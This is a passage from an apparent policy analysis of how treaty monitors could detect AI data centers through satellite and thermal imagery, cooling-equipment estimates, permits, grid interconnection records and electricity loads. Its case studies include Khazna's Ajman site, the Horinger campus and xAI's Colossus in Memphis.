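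China would be the hardest country to search in an agreement between the two leading AI powers. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 data center facilities there, with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts. Earlier published estimates of China's capacity differed by a factor of 15. The mapped facilities average about 24 megawatts, so a forbidden site of a few tens of megawatts would not stand out by size.

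Covering the whole country with sharp images would also be expensive. Commercial providers charge about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Even at $15, one complete set of images of China's 9.6 million square kilometers would cost about $144 million. Intelligence agencies have their own satellites and don't pay these prices, but they still need people or software to examine the images.

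Software could screen the images first, but it would raise false alarms. If a country had a million large buildings and a program wrongly flagged only 1% of them, analysts would have to rule out 10,000 buildings to identify a few dozen real data centers. The Federation of American Scientists calls automated detection of data centers mostly conceptual so far. The practical approach is therefore to look for cleared land in cheap images, rule out sites that have an innocent explanation, and order sharp images of the rest.

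### When images and announcements disagree: Ajman

Once a data center's location is known, satellite images can add to what the builder has announced. Khazna, the largest data center builder in the Middle East and North Africa, plans a data center in Ajman with 20 halls of 5 MW each. The Federation of American Scientists compared the company's announcements with free images of the site.

| Date | Khazna's announcements | What the images showed |
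|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | none about this site | two fenced yards with vehicles and storage units |
| 14–15 Oct 2024 | ground broken; operation by the third quarter of 2025 | site perimeter and disturbed ground |
| 3–21 Apr 2025 | steel structures complete; initial phase due December 2026 | foundations unfinished on 3 April |
| 22 Aug 2025 | – | steel frame close to complete, bare foundation at the eastern end |
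| 13 Nov 2025 | – | roof well advanced |

A Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement confirms that construction had started. The claim about the steel was at least four months early, unless Khazna meant something else by "steel structures", a possibility the Federation of American Scientists leaves open. The April image is 18 days older than the press release, but that gap can't explain the disagreement, because images from late May and June still show what are probably concrete slabs being laid. Anyone who looked at the site in April 2025 could also have seen that it could not be operating by September.

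The May 2024 image is more relevant to detection. It was taken five months before Khazna announced the project and shows only fences, vehicles and storage units next to a housing development. An analyst could have seen that somebody was preparing to build, but would have had no reason to connect the site with AI. Khazna was eager for publicity and made its progress look faster than it was, whereas a violator would publish nothing, so monitors would have to start from an image like this one.

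### From cooling equipment to capacity

A data center's cooling equipment limits how much computing it can do. Epoch AI's analysts identify the type of each cooling unit in a high-resolution image, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans' diameter and the space that each unit takes up. A statistical model, which they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these measurements into the heat that one unit can remove. The power available for computing follows from:

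computing power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment must also remove. One building at Google's data center in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which is about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

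Epoch AI knows the true cooling capacity in two cases, and the model was almost exactly right in both. In other cases it has only an independent estimate, such as one based on the number of chips, and the model's results are between 77% and 118% of those estimates. The model is probably somewhat less accurate than this range implies, because its errors were larger at first and Epoch AI adjusted it using the same reference data. Epoch AI's estimate that 80% of results are correct to within a factor of 1.4 is a more cautious guide. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be half or twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

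Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause much larger errors. When Epoch AI's analysts first examined Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, they mistook its air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. The model estimated 1.5 gigawatts, an error that was obvious only because the figure was unrealistically large for the building. The method also fails on Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as racks draw more power.

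An agreement needs more precise estimates when a site is close to the limit. If a site's power is estimated at 100 MW with an error factor of 1.4, the true figure could be anywhere from 71 to 140 MW. That whole range is far more than 5,000 H100s would use, so the estimate is precise enough for a cap of that size, but it would not settle a dispute about a cap of 100,000.

### What images could not settle at Horinger

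Cottier and Bye applied the cooling model to the four apparently finished Horinger buildings with dense cooling and estimated that they could support 286 MW of computing power. Satellite images don't show whether the racks inside a building are full, so Epoch AI estimates actual use by multiplying that figure by 76%, the reported share of rack space in use across the surrounding development zone. This gives about 216 MW.

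The images gave good evidence that three of the buildings were running. One showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had colored "ghosts", which appear when a fan is turning because the satellite records different colors at slightly different moments. Such signs date the start of operation only roughly. Building 4 was not yet at full capacity on 5 March 2026 and was operational on 12 May, so the change happened sometime in those ten weeks. The fourth building to be finished had shown no sign of operation by November. Epoch AI forecasts that it will start in December, based on a local government notice and an allowance of three months for installing servers.

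The number of chips is much less certain than the power. Cottier and Bye inferred the chip types from Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after they are sold. They estimate that 81,000 H100-equivalents are in operation, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The best estimate puts Horinger well over Aguirre's proposed cap of about 50,000 H100s, but the range extends below that cap, so Horinger could be under it. The whole range is above the lower cap of about 5,000 H100s proposed by Miotti and colleagues.

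In 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing power, argued that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips or the power they draw, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Horinger supports their claim about chips, but they seem to have been too pessimistic about power, at least for buildings with their cooling equipment outside.

Images also can't show how much the campus will eventually grow. One report describes a second phase that could bring Horinger to 50 buildings, but nobody has confirmed it, and only one further building was under construction in August 2026.

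### What thermal images add

Thermal images measure the heat a surface gives off, so they can help distinguish a running data center from an idle one. Scher and Thiergart point out that a data center in use may stay within a narrow temperature range because its chips run and need cooling around the clock. An office or a shop would warm and cool with its working hours.

Thermal review can correct a visual judgment. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50 MW building at the Vineland data center with a reported startup date of October 2025. Drone images from 9 March 2026 show its rooftop cooling fully installed. The building looked ready from the outside, but the thermal review found that it was still not operating five months after the reported date.

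Drones need access to the airspace, which a violator's government could refuse. Satellites don't need this access, but their thermal images are coarser. In March 2026, the British company SatVu launched its HotSat-2 satellite, which has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. At that resolution, a 10 MW facility of 2,000 square meters covers about 160 pixels, and a container covers two or three. According to DataCentreNews UK, SatVu can take images by day and by night, and says a future group of satellites could revisit a site up to 20 times a day. That would reduce τ to little more than an hour.

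In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, SatVu promises customers they will see data centers go live as it happens, regardless of weather. Thick cloud blocks thermal infrared as well as visible light, so the claim about weather is too strong. SatVu and SynMax both sell monitoring, but the Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal images of data centers as work to be done.

Thermal images might be most useful for buildings like Amazon's, whose cooling equipment is hard to see but which still have to release heat. They can't give early warning of construction, because a data center gives off little heat until its computers run. If an agreement forbids certain training runs rather than buildings, the first heat may mark the earliest possible start of a violation, though it won't show what work the chips are doing.

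### Why smaller sites are harder to recognize

Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program for identifying data centers from satellite images, provides the most direct test of how recognition depends on size. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

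The result is less precise than the 10 MW threshold suggests. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might start to fail anywhere in that range. If the program could find half of all small sites, it would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of large sites, but if there were 20, finding all of them would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to 14%. They acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis, and that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort or by intelligence agencies.

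The physics of cooling is a separate reason to expect the signal to fade. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the equipment needed by data centers of three sizes with the equipment already on US commercial buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Heat to remove | Usual cooling | Similar equipment on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | cooling towers on 3% of buildings up to 18,500 m², and on 43% of larger ones |
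| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | central chillers on 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | small units like ordinary air conditioners | packaged air conditioning on 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space |

A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment that is unusually large for its building. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW and normally serve very large buildings, so a row of tall towers next to a 2,000-square-meter hall is strange enough to attract attention.

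A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers, the long boxes found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. Koopmanschap and Barten consider them unremarkable on a small or mid-size building. Their figures suggest they are still a little unusual there, since only 3% of buildings have central chillers and those buildings tend to be large. But an analyst would have to check a great many ordinary buildings to find one data center.

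A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a shipping container with a few outdoor cooling units. Nearly half of US commercial buildings have similar units, so even a perfectly sharp image would not help identify the facility.

These limits depend on heat, while most of the draft agreements set limits on computing capacity. With chips as efficient as those at Google's Omaha site in September 2026, 10 MW of power for computing supports about 8,300 H100-equivalents. At the efficiency Epoch AI projects for that site in 2028, the same power would support almost 23,000. A site just small enough to escape recognition would then hold nearly three times as much computing capacity as it does now.

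## How early do permits and grid records reveal a project?

In the United States, a large data center can appear in official records a year or more before crews clear the land. But the earliest records are usually confidential, or don't identify the builder or the purpose of the site. Names, addresses and equipment lists tend to become public with the permits, around the time work begins.

### Land deals and zoning

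A developer first needs a site. County registries record land sales, and a town or county decides whether to rezone the land or bring it within city limits. Deeds and zoning hearings are generally public, but the negotiations before them are not.

According to Quartz (2026), developers often buy land through shell companies, whose names reveal nothing about the real buyer. They also use intermediaries, and options that reserve a parcel before any public review. One landowner was offered 35 times the price paid for the property in 1988, but could learn the buyer's identity only by signing a nondisclosure agreement. Such a high offer suggests that a large project is planned, but doesn't show what kind.

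Local officials often know about a project long before residents do. Wisconsin Watch found that officials in Beaver Dam, a Wisconsin city of 16,000 people, hid a $1 billion Meta project for more than a year. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reports that the sociologist Eric Bonds and a research partner found nondisclosure agreements in at least 25 of 31 data center projects in Virginia. Officials who refuse to sign may not be told about a project. Spotlight PA (2026) describes an elected official in Pennsylvania who turned down an agreement with the energy company Talen and learned only months later that the company was building a data center.

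Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026) describes nondisclosure agreements as common practice in the US and elsewhere, so secrecy alone does not indicate a violation. Zoning decisions can also be vague. The Frontier reports that Sand Springs, Oklahoma, annexed a vacant site before the city knew of any definite plan for a data center there. A monitor who watched only land deals would get early warning of many projects but would rarely know which ones involved AI.

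### Interconnection requests

A developer who wants grid power sends the utility an interconnection request, which gives the amount of power, the location and the planned start date. The utility or grid operator then studies whether the lines and substations can carry the load. Developers apply early because these studies and any new lines can take years.

Texas has the best evidence of how early grid records reveal a project. By October 2025, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, was studying more than 200 GW of requests from large users. Most aimed to start by the second quarter of 2028, at most 32 months later, according to Henry's *Large Load Update*. A developer who planned to start then and built at Abilene's pace of 16 months would clear the land up to 16 months after October 2025, or up to eight months after if the build took two years.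 These figures are rough because some developers had applied well before October and others wanted power before 2028.

If monitors recognized a forbidden project from a request filed 32 months before its first operation, they would have that much warning, compared with 14 months in the earlier illustration for Abilene.

But outsiders can't see the individual requests. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive, gives totals by utility, quarter of submission and planned start date, but doesn't list projects. Slides with such totals are the only public record, according to *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record* by the independent tracker lli-radar. A monitor would need access to utilities' and ERCOT's files.

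Even with access, the monitor would have to sort through many projects that nobody will build. By mid-2026, ERCOT had more than 438 GW of requests, five times its record peak demand, and almost 90% came from data centers (ERCOT, 2026). A company only had to fill in an information form to join the queue (The Texas Tribune, 2026). More than 300 GW of the requests had no studies submitted, and some did not even have a confirmed connection point, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*. Developers also make locations compete for the same project, so a single data center may appear in the records of several places.

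According to lli-radar, by March 2026 ERCOT had approved 9.0 GW of large loads to start drawing power (about 2% of the queue), and 3.9 GW were operating (about 0.9%). The share of requests that eventually leads to a data center will probably be higher, because most requests are too recent to have produced one yet.

Deposits could remove many of the speculative requests. In March 2026, Texas regulators proposed that applicants prove they control the site and deposit $50,000 per megawatt. For a 100 MW data center, that is $5 million, less than 0.2% of the whole site's cost of roughly $3 billion in Epoch AI's model. A violator could easily afford this, but would then have fewer speculative projects to hide among.

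ERCOT applies this process only to loads of about 75 MW or more. Using the power figures given earlier, a site just below that limit could run about 40,000 H100s, eight times the cap proposed by Miotti and colleagues. With chips as efficient as those Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha data center in 2028, it could hold about 140,000 H100-equivalents. The local utility would still know about the load, but ERCOT's queue would not include it.

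Texas is asking for much of the information a treaty monitor would want. In August 2026, the governor ordered an audit of every data center project in the queue to connect to the grid. Developers must disclose who owns and controls the project, how much power it will generate itself, and how it will be cooled, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Some data centers had allegedly failed to answer an earlier state survey of their power and water use, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026). This time the state will refuse to connect any project that doesn't comply. ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, paused its studies for the audit, which it expects to finish in December, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be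 Done in December*.

### Air permits

An air permit identifies a project much more precisely. Data centers normally need one because their backup diesel generators pollute the air, and gas turbines require one too. Environmental agencies hold the applications, and many publish them online. According to Epoch AI, an application often includes the address, owner, blueprints, number of planned buildings, number of generators and capacity of each generator.

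An analyst can estimate a site's size from the backup generators listed in its permit application, before anyone has installed the cooling equipment. If an application listed 60 generators of 3 MW each, the backup capacity would be 180 MW, about as much power as a site with 100,000 H100s uses. But the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup capacity than their peak power, and Meta's tents have no backup diesel generators at all. A low figure in a permit therefore doesn't prove that a site is small.

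Federal rules have traditionally put this permit ahead of some of the construction. Without it, a developer may not lay foundations or underground pipes for the equipment that causes emissions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers* (2026). Regulators have since given developers more freedom to start early:

- In September 2025, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued guidance that lets them begin work unrelated to emissions before they have the permit, as Bloomberg Government's *EPA Issues Air Permit Guidance to Speed Data Center Projects* (2025) reported.
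- In January 2026, Virginia issued similar guidance for smaller sources of pollution, including backup generators, according to Truthout's *Trump's EPA Wants to Fast-Track Construction of Gas Plants, Data Centers*.
- In May 2026, the EPA proposed a rule that would confirm which work can begin before the permit, according to Sidley's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* (2026).

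Developers still need the permit, but the agency may now issue it after the walls have gone up. Monitors should therefore look for the application, which has to come earlier.

### Water permits, building permits and equipment orders

Water and building permits usually follow once the design is fairly settled. Local governments often publish them in online databases, which Epoch AI searches with AI tools. It considers permits one of the most reliable sources about future plans, although companies often change the size or schedule of a project afterwards. Other local documents can also help, such as the tax agreement Epoch AI used for Crusoe's Goodnight campus in Texas.

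Equipment orders are private contracts, so outsiders learn about them only if the buyer or supplier discloses them. An order for large gas turbines could be one of the earliest signs of a project, since some turbines take seven years to arrive. Chip sales come much later. Epoch AI assumes chips go into service about three months after sale, by which time most of the building work is over.

| Record | Who holds it | Is it public? | When it usually appears |
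|---|---|---|---|
| Land option or sale | buyer and seller; county registry for sales | sales are, but often without the real buyer's name | sometimes more than a year before construction |
| Rezoning or annexation | town or county | yes, but the purpose may be vague | before construction |
| Interconnection request | utility and grid operator | only as totals in Texas | roughly 8–16 months before clearing for a 2028 start in Texas |
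| Air permit | environmental agency | often | before work on generators or turbines, but sometimes after work on the building starts |
| Water and building permits | local government | often | shortly before or during construction |
| Equipment orders | buyer and supplier | rarely | turbines up to years before operation, chips about three months before |

Apart from the Texas figures, the timings in the table are typical positions in the sequence, because nobody has measured them across many projects.

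### Uneven rules and on-site generation

A developer who dislikes one state's rules can build in another. In 2024, Mississippi passed a law that lets utilities build gas plants for data centers without public or regulatory review, according to Thomas (2026, *Data Center Development Is Booming in States That Voted For Trump*). xAI put turbines for a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, across the border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

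New sites also have fewer neighbors who might notice them. Thomas found that the typical data center had 3.1 million people within 50 miles at the end of 2023, while the typical one now under construction has 1.8 million.

A data center that generates all its own power doesn't need an interconnection request, and its consumption never appears in a utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a violator could defeat power monitoring fairly easily at any scale. That seems right for power records alone, but a large power plant leaves other evidence. Its construction is visible in satellite images, as at Abilene, and it needs turbines, a fuel supply and, in the United States, an air permit.

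Many companies combine grid power with their own generation. ERCOT offers a special route for customers who build their own generation and so need less from the grid. These customers still have to apply, but the size of their grid connection doesn't indicate the size of the data center.

### China and the Gulf

There is much less evidence about records in China and the Gulf. Epoch AI warns that rules on publishing permits vary widely around the world, and that without permits it can't predict far ahead how a site will develop, especially before construction starts.

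Some Chinese records are public, such as the local government notice that Epoch AI used in its forecast for the next building at Horinger. But that building was already visible in satellite images, so the notice provides little evidence about whether Chinese records would reveal a new site before work began.

Public warning can be very short in the Gulf, at least judging by one site, which can't represent the whole region. Khazna announced its Ajman data center only when it broke ground, so an outsider who relied on the company's announcements would have had no warning before construction. Local authorities and the utility presumably knew much earlier.

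An agreement between the United States and China might therefore start out lopsided. Chinese analysts could learn a lot about American projects from public permits, while American analysts would depend more on satellites and whatever access the agreement gave them.

### What electricity use can reveal

Once a data center is running, its utility can see from the meter how much power it draws. Grid operators also measure the flow through large substations. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a data center's typical power use as high, continuous and flat, because its chips and cooling run day and night. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night.

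A simple measure of flatness is the load factor:

load factor = average power ÷ peak power

A data center that draws a steady 10 MW has a load factor of 100%. An office complex that draws 10 MW for ten hours a day and 3 MW for the other fourteen averages 5.9 MW, so its load factor is 59%. A utility could tell these two customers apart with a spreadsheet.

The data center would be harder to distinguish from other users that run around the clock. At 10 MW and above, these include cryptocurrency mines, aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and many ordinary data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low. At 1 MW, they also include cold-storage warehouses, supermarkets and telephone exchanges. At 100 kW, millions of businesses in the United States alone have a similar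 load.

Changes in a site's electricity use over time can help distinguish AI data centers from cryptocurrency mines. Miners often shut down when electricity is expensive, while the owner of an AI data center loses more by leaving costly chips idle. But ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, now offers data centers earlier access to the grid if they accept cuts to their power when the grid is under stress, so AI data centers' electricity use may come to look more like that of mines.

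Like thermal images, load records can't give early warning of construction. They could still help catch a forbidden training run if monitors receive them quickly. The first building at Abilene could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days, so a monthly electricity bill might arrive after the run was over. Hourly meter data could show the new load on the first day.

### The search for cryptocurrency mines

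The US government has already searched the country for large computing loads. In February 2024, its energy statistics agency, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), published *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations*, which identifies 137 cryptocurrency mines. These are halls or containers full of machines that earn digital currency by solving numerical puzzles. EIA found the maximum power use of 101 of the mines, which totaled 10,275 MW, or about 102 MW each on average.

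The agency found the mines by searching trade publications, company financial reports and news articles, and from mining companies' answers to letters from members of Congress, not by looking for flat loads. Electricity data played a small part. At five small power plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania, output rose sharply from 2021, after miners moved in, and more of the power was used on site. Even there, the agency relied on press articles and company reports to connect the plants with mining.

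It is hard to say how many mines the search missed. The 101 mines would use about 70 terawatt-hours a year if they ran at 80% of capacity. The EIA separately estimated, from the University of Cambridge's index of Bitcoin mining, that mines in the whole country use 25 to 91 terawatt-hours a year. The search may have found most of the capacity, but the range is too wide to tell. The high average size of the mines it found suggests that small ones are underrepresented. Small mines are also often exempt from local permits, according to Truthout's *Crypto Mining May Use More Electricity Than the Entire State of Washington*.

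The EIA's count of US cryptocurrency mines came about five years after the industry began to grow rapidly. The EIA wasn't trying to detect each mine as soon as it opened, so that gap doesn't measure detection delay. Still, large computing loads can evidently run for a long time without appearing on any national list.

The agency then tried to require miners to report their electricity use every month. It halted the survey after two mining companies sued, according to Laila Kearney of Reuters. In March 2026, it took a more cautious approach to data centers and began voluntary pilot surveys in three regions. The agency identified 196 companies in those regions and planned to ask each about at least one data center (EIA, 2026). It has promised a mandatory survey after the pilots, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

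The utilities that supplied the mines knew how much power each one used, but that information was often in private contracts. A federal agency struggled to collect it despite having legal power to demand energy data. An agreement that relies on load records would have to specify in advance who must hand them over and how soon, or legal disputes could take up much of the detection window.

### When the watched state controls the records

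A government that violates an agreement can undermine all of these records by waiving permits, ordering a utility to keep quiet or keeping a project out of the files. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that power monitoring needs utilities to cooperate, which limits its use against a hostile state. The search for cryptocurrency mines doesn't show whether such records would reveal a government's project, because the miners were private companies and many publicized their sites.

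The agreement could require states to grant access. Scher and Thiergart propose inspections, interviews and protection for whistleblowers, and acknowledge that verification needs some participation from the countries being monitored. A state could still falsify its records, but they would have to match what satellites and inspectors can see. If a satellite image showed a building with large chillers and the utility's files had no matching customer, the missing record would be a reason to inspect the site.

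Access to electricity records would also make satellite searches more manageable. If only 2% of the 10,000 false alarms in the earlier example had a flat load above 10 MW, the records would reduce the list to 200. Buildings with a lot of cooling equipment also tend to use a lot of power, so Koopmanschap and Barten are too optimistic in calling the two methods independent. The real list would probably be longer than 200, though still far shorter than 10,000.

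Sales records from foreign suppliers in the chip industry could reveal a large purchase even if the buyer's government published nothing. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. These records are less useful for monitoring a country that makes its own chips, as China increasingly does, and they can't account for chips already in storage.

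Intelligence agencies can also look for records without permission, by recruiting people or intercepting communications. They may well learn of a secret project from a planner or a utility employee before construction starts. But no public evidence shows how often they would succeed or how long it would take, so counting on a particular number of months would be risky.

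## How much warning does a converted building give?

Elon Musk's AI company xAI turned an empty factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into one of the world's largest AI data centers within about six months of choosing the site. The public heard of the plan three months before Musk said the computers were running. By comparison, monitors who recognized a new campus like Abilene two months after land clearing would have had 14 months of warning.

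### What an existing building removes

A conversion skips land clearing, the earliest sign of construction that satellites can detect. The main building in Memphis covers 785,000 square feet, or about 730 pixels of a free Sentinel-2 image, but it was standing long before xAI arrived, so a program that searches for newly bare ground would have found little to flag. The Federation of American Scientists warns that data centers in existing buildings may lack the features that make large campuses recognizable.

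The factory still needed a lot of new equipment. The table compares what was already there with what xAI added. It is based on the Federation's study and Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024).

| Need | Already there | Added for xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Building | one very large hall | – |
| Grid power | 8 MW from a neighboring substation | two substations of about 150 MW each |
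| On-site power | none reported | up to 35 gas turbines, backup generators |
| Cooling | a cooling tower and air conditioning | more cooling towers, rows of air-cooled chillers |
| Chips | none | 100,000 H100s, later about 200,000 chips in total |

Substations, turbines and chillers stand outdoors, where satellites and neighbors can see them. Delivery trucks are visible too, but they are normal at a factory, and the chips go straight indoors.

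The old power connection was much less useful than the building. xAI asked for 150 MW at a site that had 8 MW, an increase too large for any utility to mistake for ordinary factory use. But a small violation might not need any extra power. By the power figures given earlier, 8 MW could run about 4,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, they would take about four days to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

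### Colossus 1, from deal to operation

Musk chose an existing building, a former Electrolux appliance factory, to save time. NewsNation's *Elon Musk finally reveals 'why Memphis' for xAI supercomputer* reports that builders had quoted 18 to 24 months for a new data center, and that Musk thought waiting that long would guarantee that xAI lost to its rivals.

Forbes reports that Musk's team negotiated for a few days in March 2024, under nondisclosure agreements, and that construction began almost immediately after the deal. xAI leased the building, so there was no sale for the county to record. The table shows the number of days from each event to 2 September, the end of the weekend in which, according to Musk, the Colossus data center came online.

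| Date in 2024 | Event | Days left |
|---|---|---|
| March | deal, then start of work | 155–185 |
| 3 May | start of work by Musk's count | 122 |
| 26 May | press report of a planned supercomputer | 99 |
| 5 June | public announcement | 89 |
| June | first gas turbines appear | 64–93 |
| 9 July | utility publishes a map of the substations | 55 |
| August | environmental lawyers report 18 turbines | 2–32 |

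Musk said the project took 122 days from start to finish. Counting back from the end of that weekend gives a start date of 3 May, at least a month after the deal, so the 122 days may cover only the main installation work. The breakout time, measured from the decision to build, was five to six months.

The date of first operation is also uncertain. Data Center Dynamics says Colossus went live in July, while the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025), a legal group that opposes xAI's turbines, says June. Both may be counting the first working computers, while Musk meant the whole cluster. If July is right, the public announcement came only four to eight weeks before the first computers started.

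xAI probably could not run all 100,000 chips at full power in early September. The law center estimated that the 18 turbines could supply 50,000 homes, which is about 75 MW by the ratio the local utility used. The utility had approved another 50 MW from the grid. Together that makes 125 MW, slightly less than the servers alone can draw and enough for a complete site with 60,000 to 70,000 H100s. The estimate is rough, but even the lower figure exceeds every limit on speed or cluster size in the four draft agreements.

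Doubling the capacity took until some time in 2025. In early December 2024, WREG, a Memphis television station, still described Colossus as having 100,000 H100s. By 1 May 2025, a second phase was running on turbines, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). The grid had not kept up. Mathews (2025) reported in *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk's ... expansion plans* that the utility was still working on xAI's first request when the company announced its expansion plans. Data Center Dynamics dates the 150 MW connection to November 2024, but that is probably when the utilities approved it. The chamber says xAI was receiving that power from a new substation by May.

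### What outsiders knew at the time

The press learned of the project in May but badly misjudged how quickly it would be finished. The Daily Memphian's *The xAI gigafactory could be ready this summer or fall* (2024) says that a business publication reported on 26 May that the supercomputer would be ready by August 2025. Anyone who planned a response around that report would have expected to have well over a year before the supercomputer was ready, but had 99 days. The Daily Memphian corrected the estimate on 17 June, when a person familiar with the project said it could be ready eight to twelve months early.

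Monitors may detect a conversion in good time and still respond too late, because they assume it will take as long as building a new campus.

The city council learned of the project when it was announced, or the night before. Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, who represents the district, heard about it on the evening news. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Velocity Meets Potency* (2024) said only that xAI would occupy a former manufacturing facility, and at the press conference the Chamber's chief executive refused to say where, citing global security concerns. The utilities had been involved since the negotiations in March, so a monitor with access to their files could have had five or six months of warning instead of three.

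It is unclear how soon outsiders would have identified the site if xAI had announced nothing. Residents could see the turbines from June. But the factory is in an industrial area with a steel mill, an oil refinery and a large power plant across the road, so a few more exhaust stacks would not have suggested an AI data center.

Satellite images seem to have played no part in the discovery. The utility marked the substations on a Google Earth image from April 2023, a year before xAI arrived, so it showed none of the new work. The Federation of American Scientists based its study of the site on an image from October 2025, when Colossus had been running for more than a year.

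The Federation inferred from that later image that a third substation could supply about 150 MW, because it was the same size as one whose capacity the utility had published. A utility statement supports the figure. Estimates based on the cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. Satellite images were therefore useful for measuring Colossus once people knew where it was.

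xAI's competitors also wanted a closer look. The Information describes how employees of a rival data center company flew over the finished conversion in a propeller plane, photographing the turbines and looking for clues about the cooling.

### The turbines in Memphis

xAI did not wait for a new substation. It trucked in gas turbines and ran them without an air permit, which led to a public dispute over how many there were and whether they were legal. The dispute is a useful test of monitoring in an open society, where residents, journalists and lawyers can photograph a site and publish what they find.

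| Date | Turbines | Evidence | Permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | first ones arrive | visible from the ground | none |
| Aug–Sept 2024 | at least 18 | lawyers' and press reports | none |
| 31 Mar 2025 | 35 | aerial photograph | application pending |
| Apr 2025 | nearly all 35 running | thermal images | application pending |
| 1 July 2025 | at least 24 | satellite image | application pending |
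| 2 July 2025 | – | county announcement | granted for 15 |
| 19 Oct 2025 | 12 | satellite image | 15 allowed |

Outsiders noticed the turbines quickly. Within about two months of the first arrivals, the Southern Environmental Law Center complained that 18 were operating without a permit. The county health department replied that it regulated such generators only if they stayed in one place for more than 364 days, and that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was responsible for mobile ones. The EPA said it was looking into the matter.

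Finding out how many turbines were running took much longer. In spring 2025, local officials maintained that xAI was operating only 15. The law center had commissioned a flight that photographed 35, and its thermal images showed that nearly all were hot. Thermal images were needed because an idle turbine looks much like a running one in an ordinary photograph.

The Federation of American Scientists seems to be wrong on two points in its history of the turbines. It writes that officials offered xAI permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, but the county and the EPA told reporters that September that xAI had no permits. The company first applied that winter, six months after the turbines started running, according to Wittenberg's *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (2025). The Federation also writes that aerial images led to the discovery of the unpermitted turbines, but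 the lawyers had reported 18 turbines about seven months before the flight. The flight showed how many more had arrived since then.

Officials never shut the turbines down. The chamber announced in May 2025 that about half would be removed within two months because the grid could now supply the first phase. In June, lawyers for the NAACP, a civil rights organization, gave notice that the group intended to sue. They argued that the 364-day exemption did not cover turbines and that xAI had in any case exceeded it, as Fortune (2025) reported.

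Two weeks later, the county granted a permit for 15 turbines. A satellite image from the day before showed at least 24 turbines still on the site, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). That December, the county's air pollution board voted six to one to reject an appeal against the permit, the Tri-State Defender reported. xAI told WREG that it had decommissioned all the temporary turbines.

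Detection (D) took about two months, and the response (R) took much longer. Eleven months passed between the lawyers' first complaint and the permit. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about two weeks on 100,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed, so xAI could have completed about twenty such runs in that time.

Governments would probably respond faster to a breach of an AI agreement than Memphis officials did to xAI's site. Those officials wanted the investment, and much of the delay came from a disagreement about which rules applied. But observers in Memphis had advantages that treaty monitors might lack, such as free access to the airspace above the site. Even so, the utility refused to give its xAI contracts to National Public Radio reporters because the reporters were not citizens of Tennessee. Foreign monitors would also be refused unless the agreement gave them a right to the documents.

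### Colossus 2 and the state line

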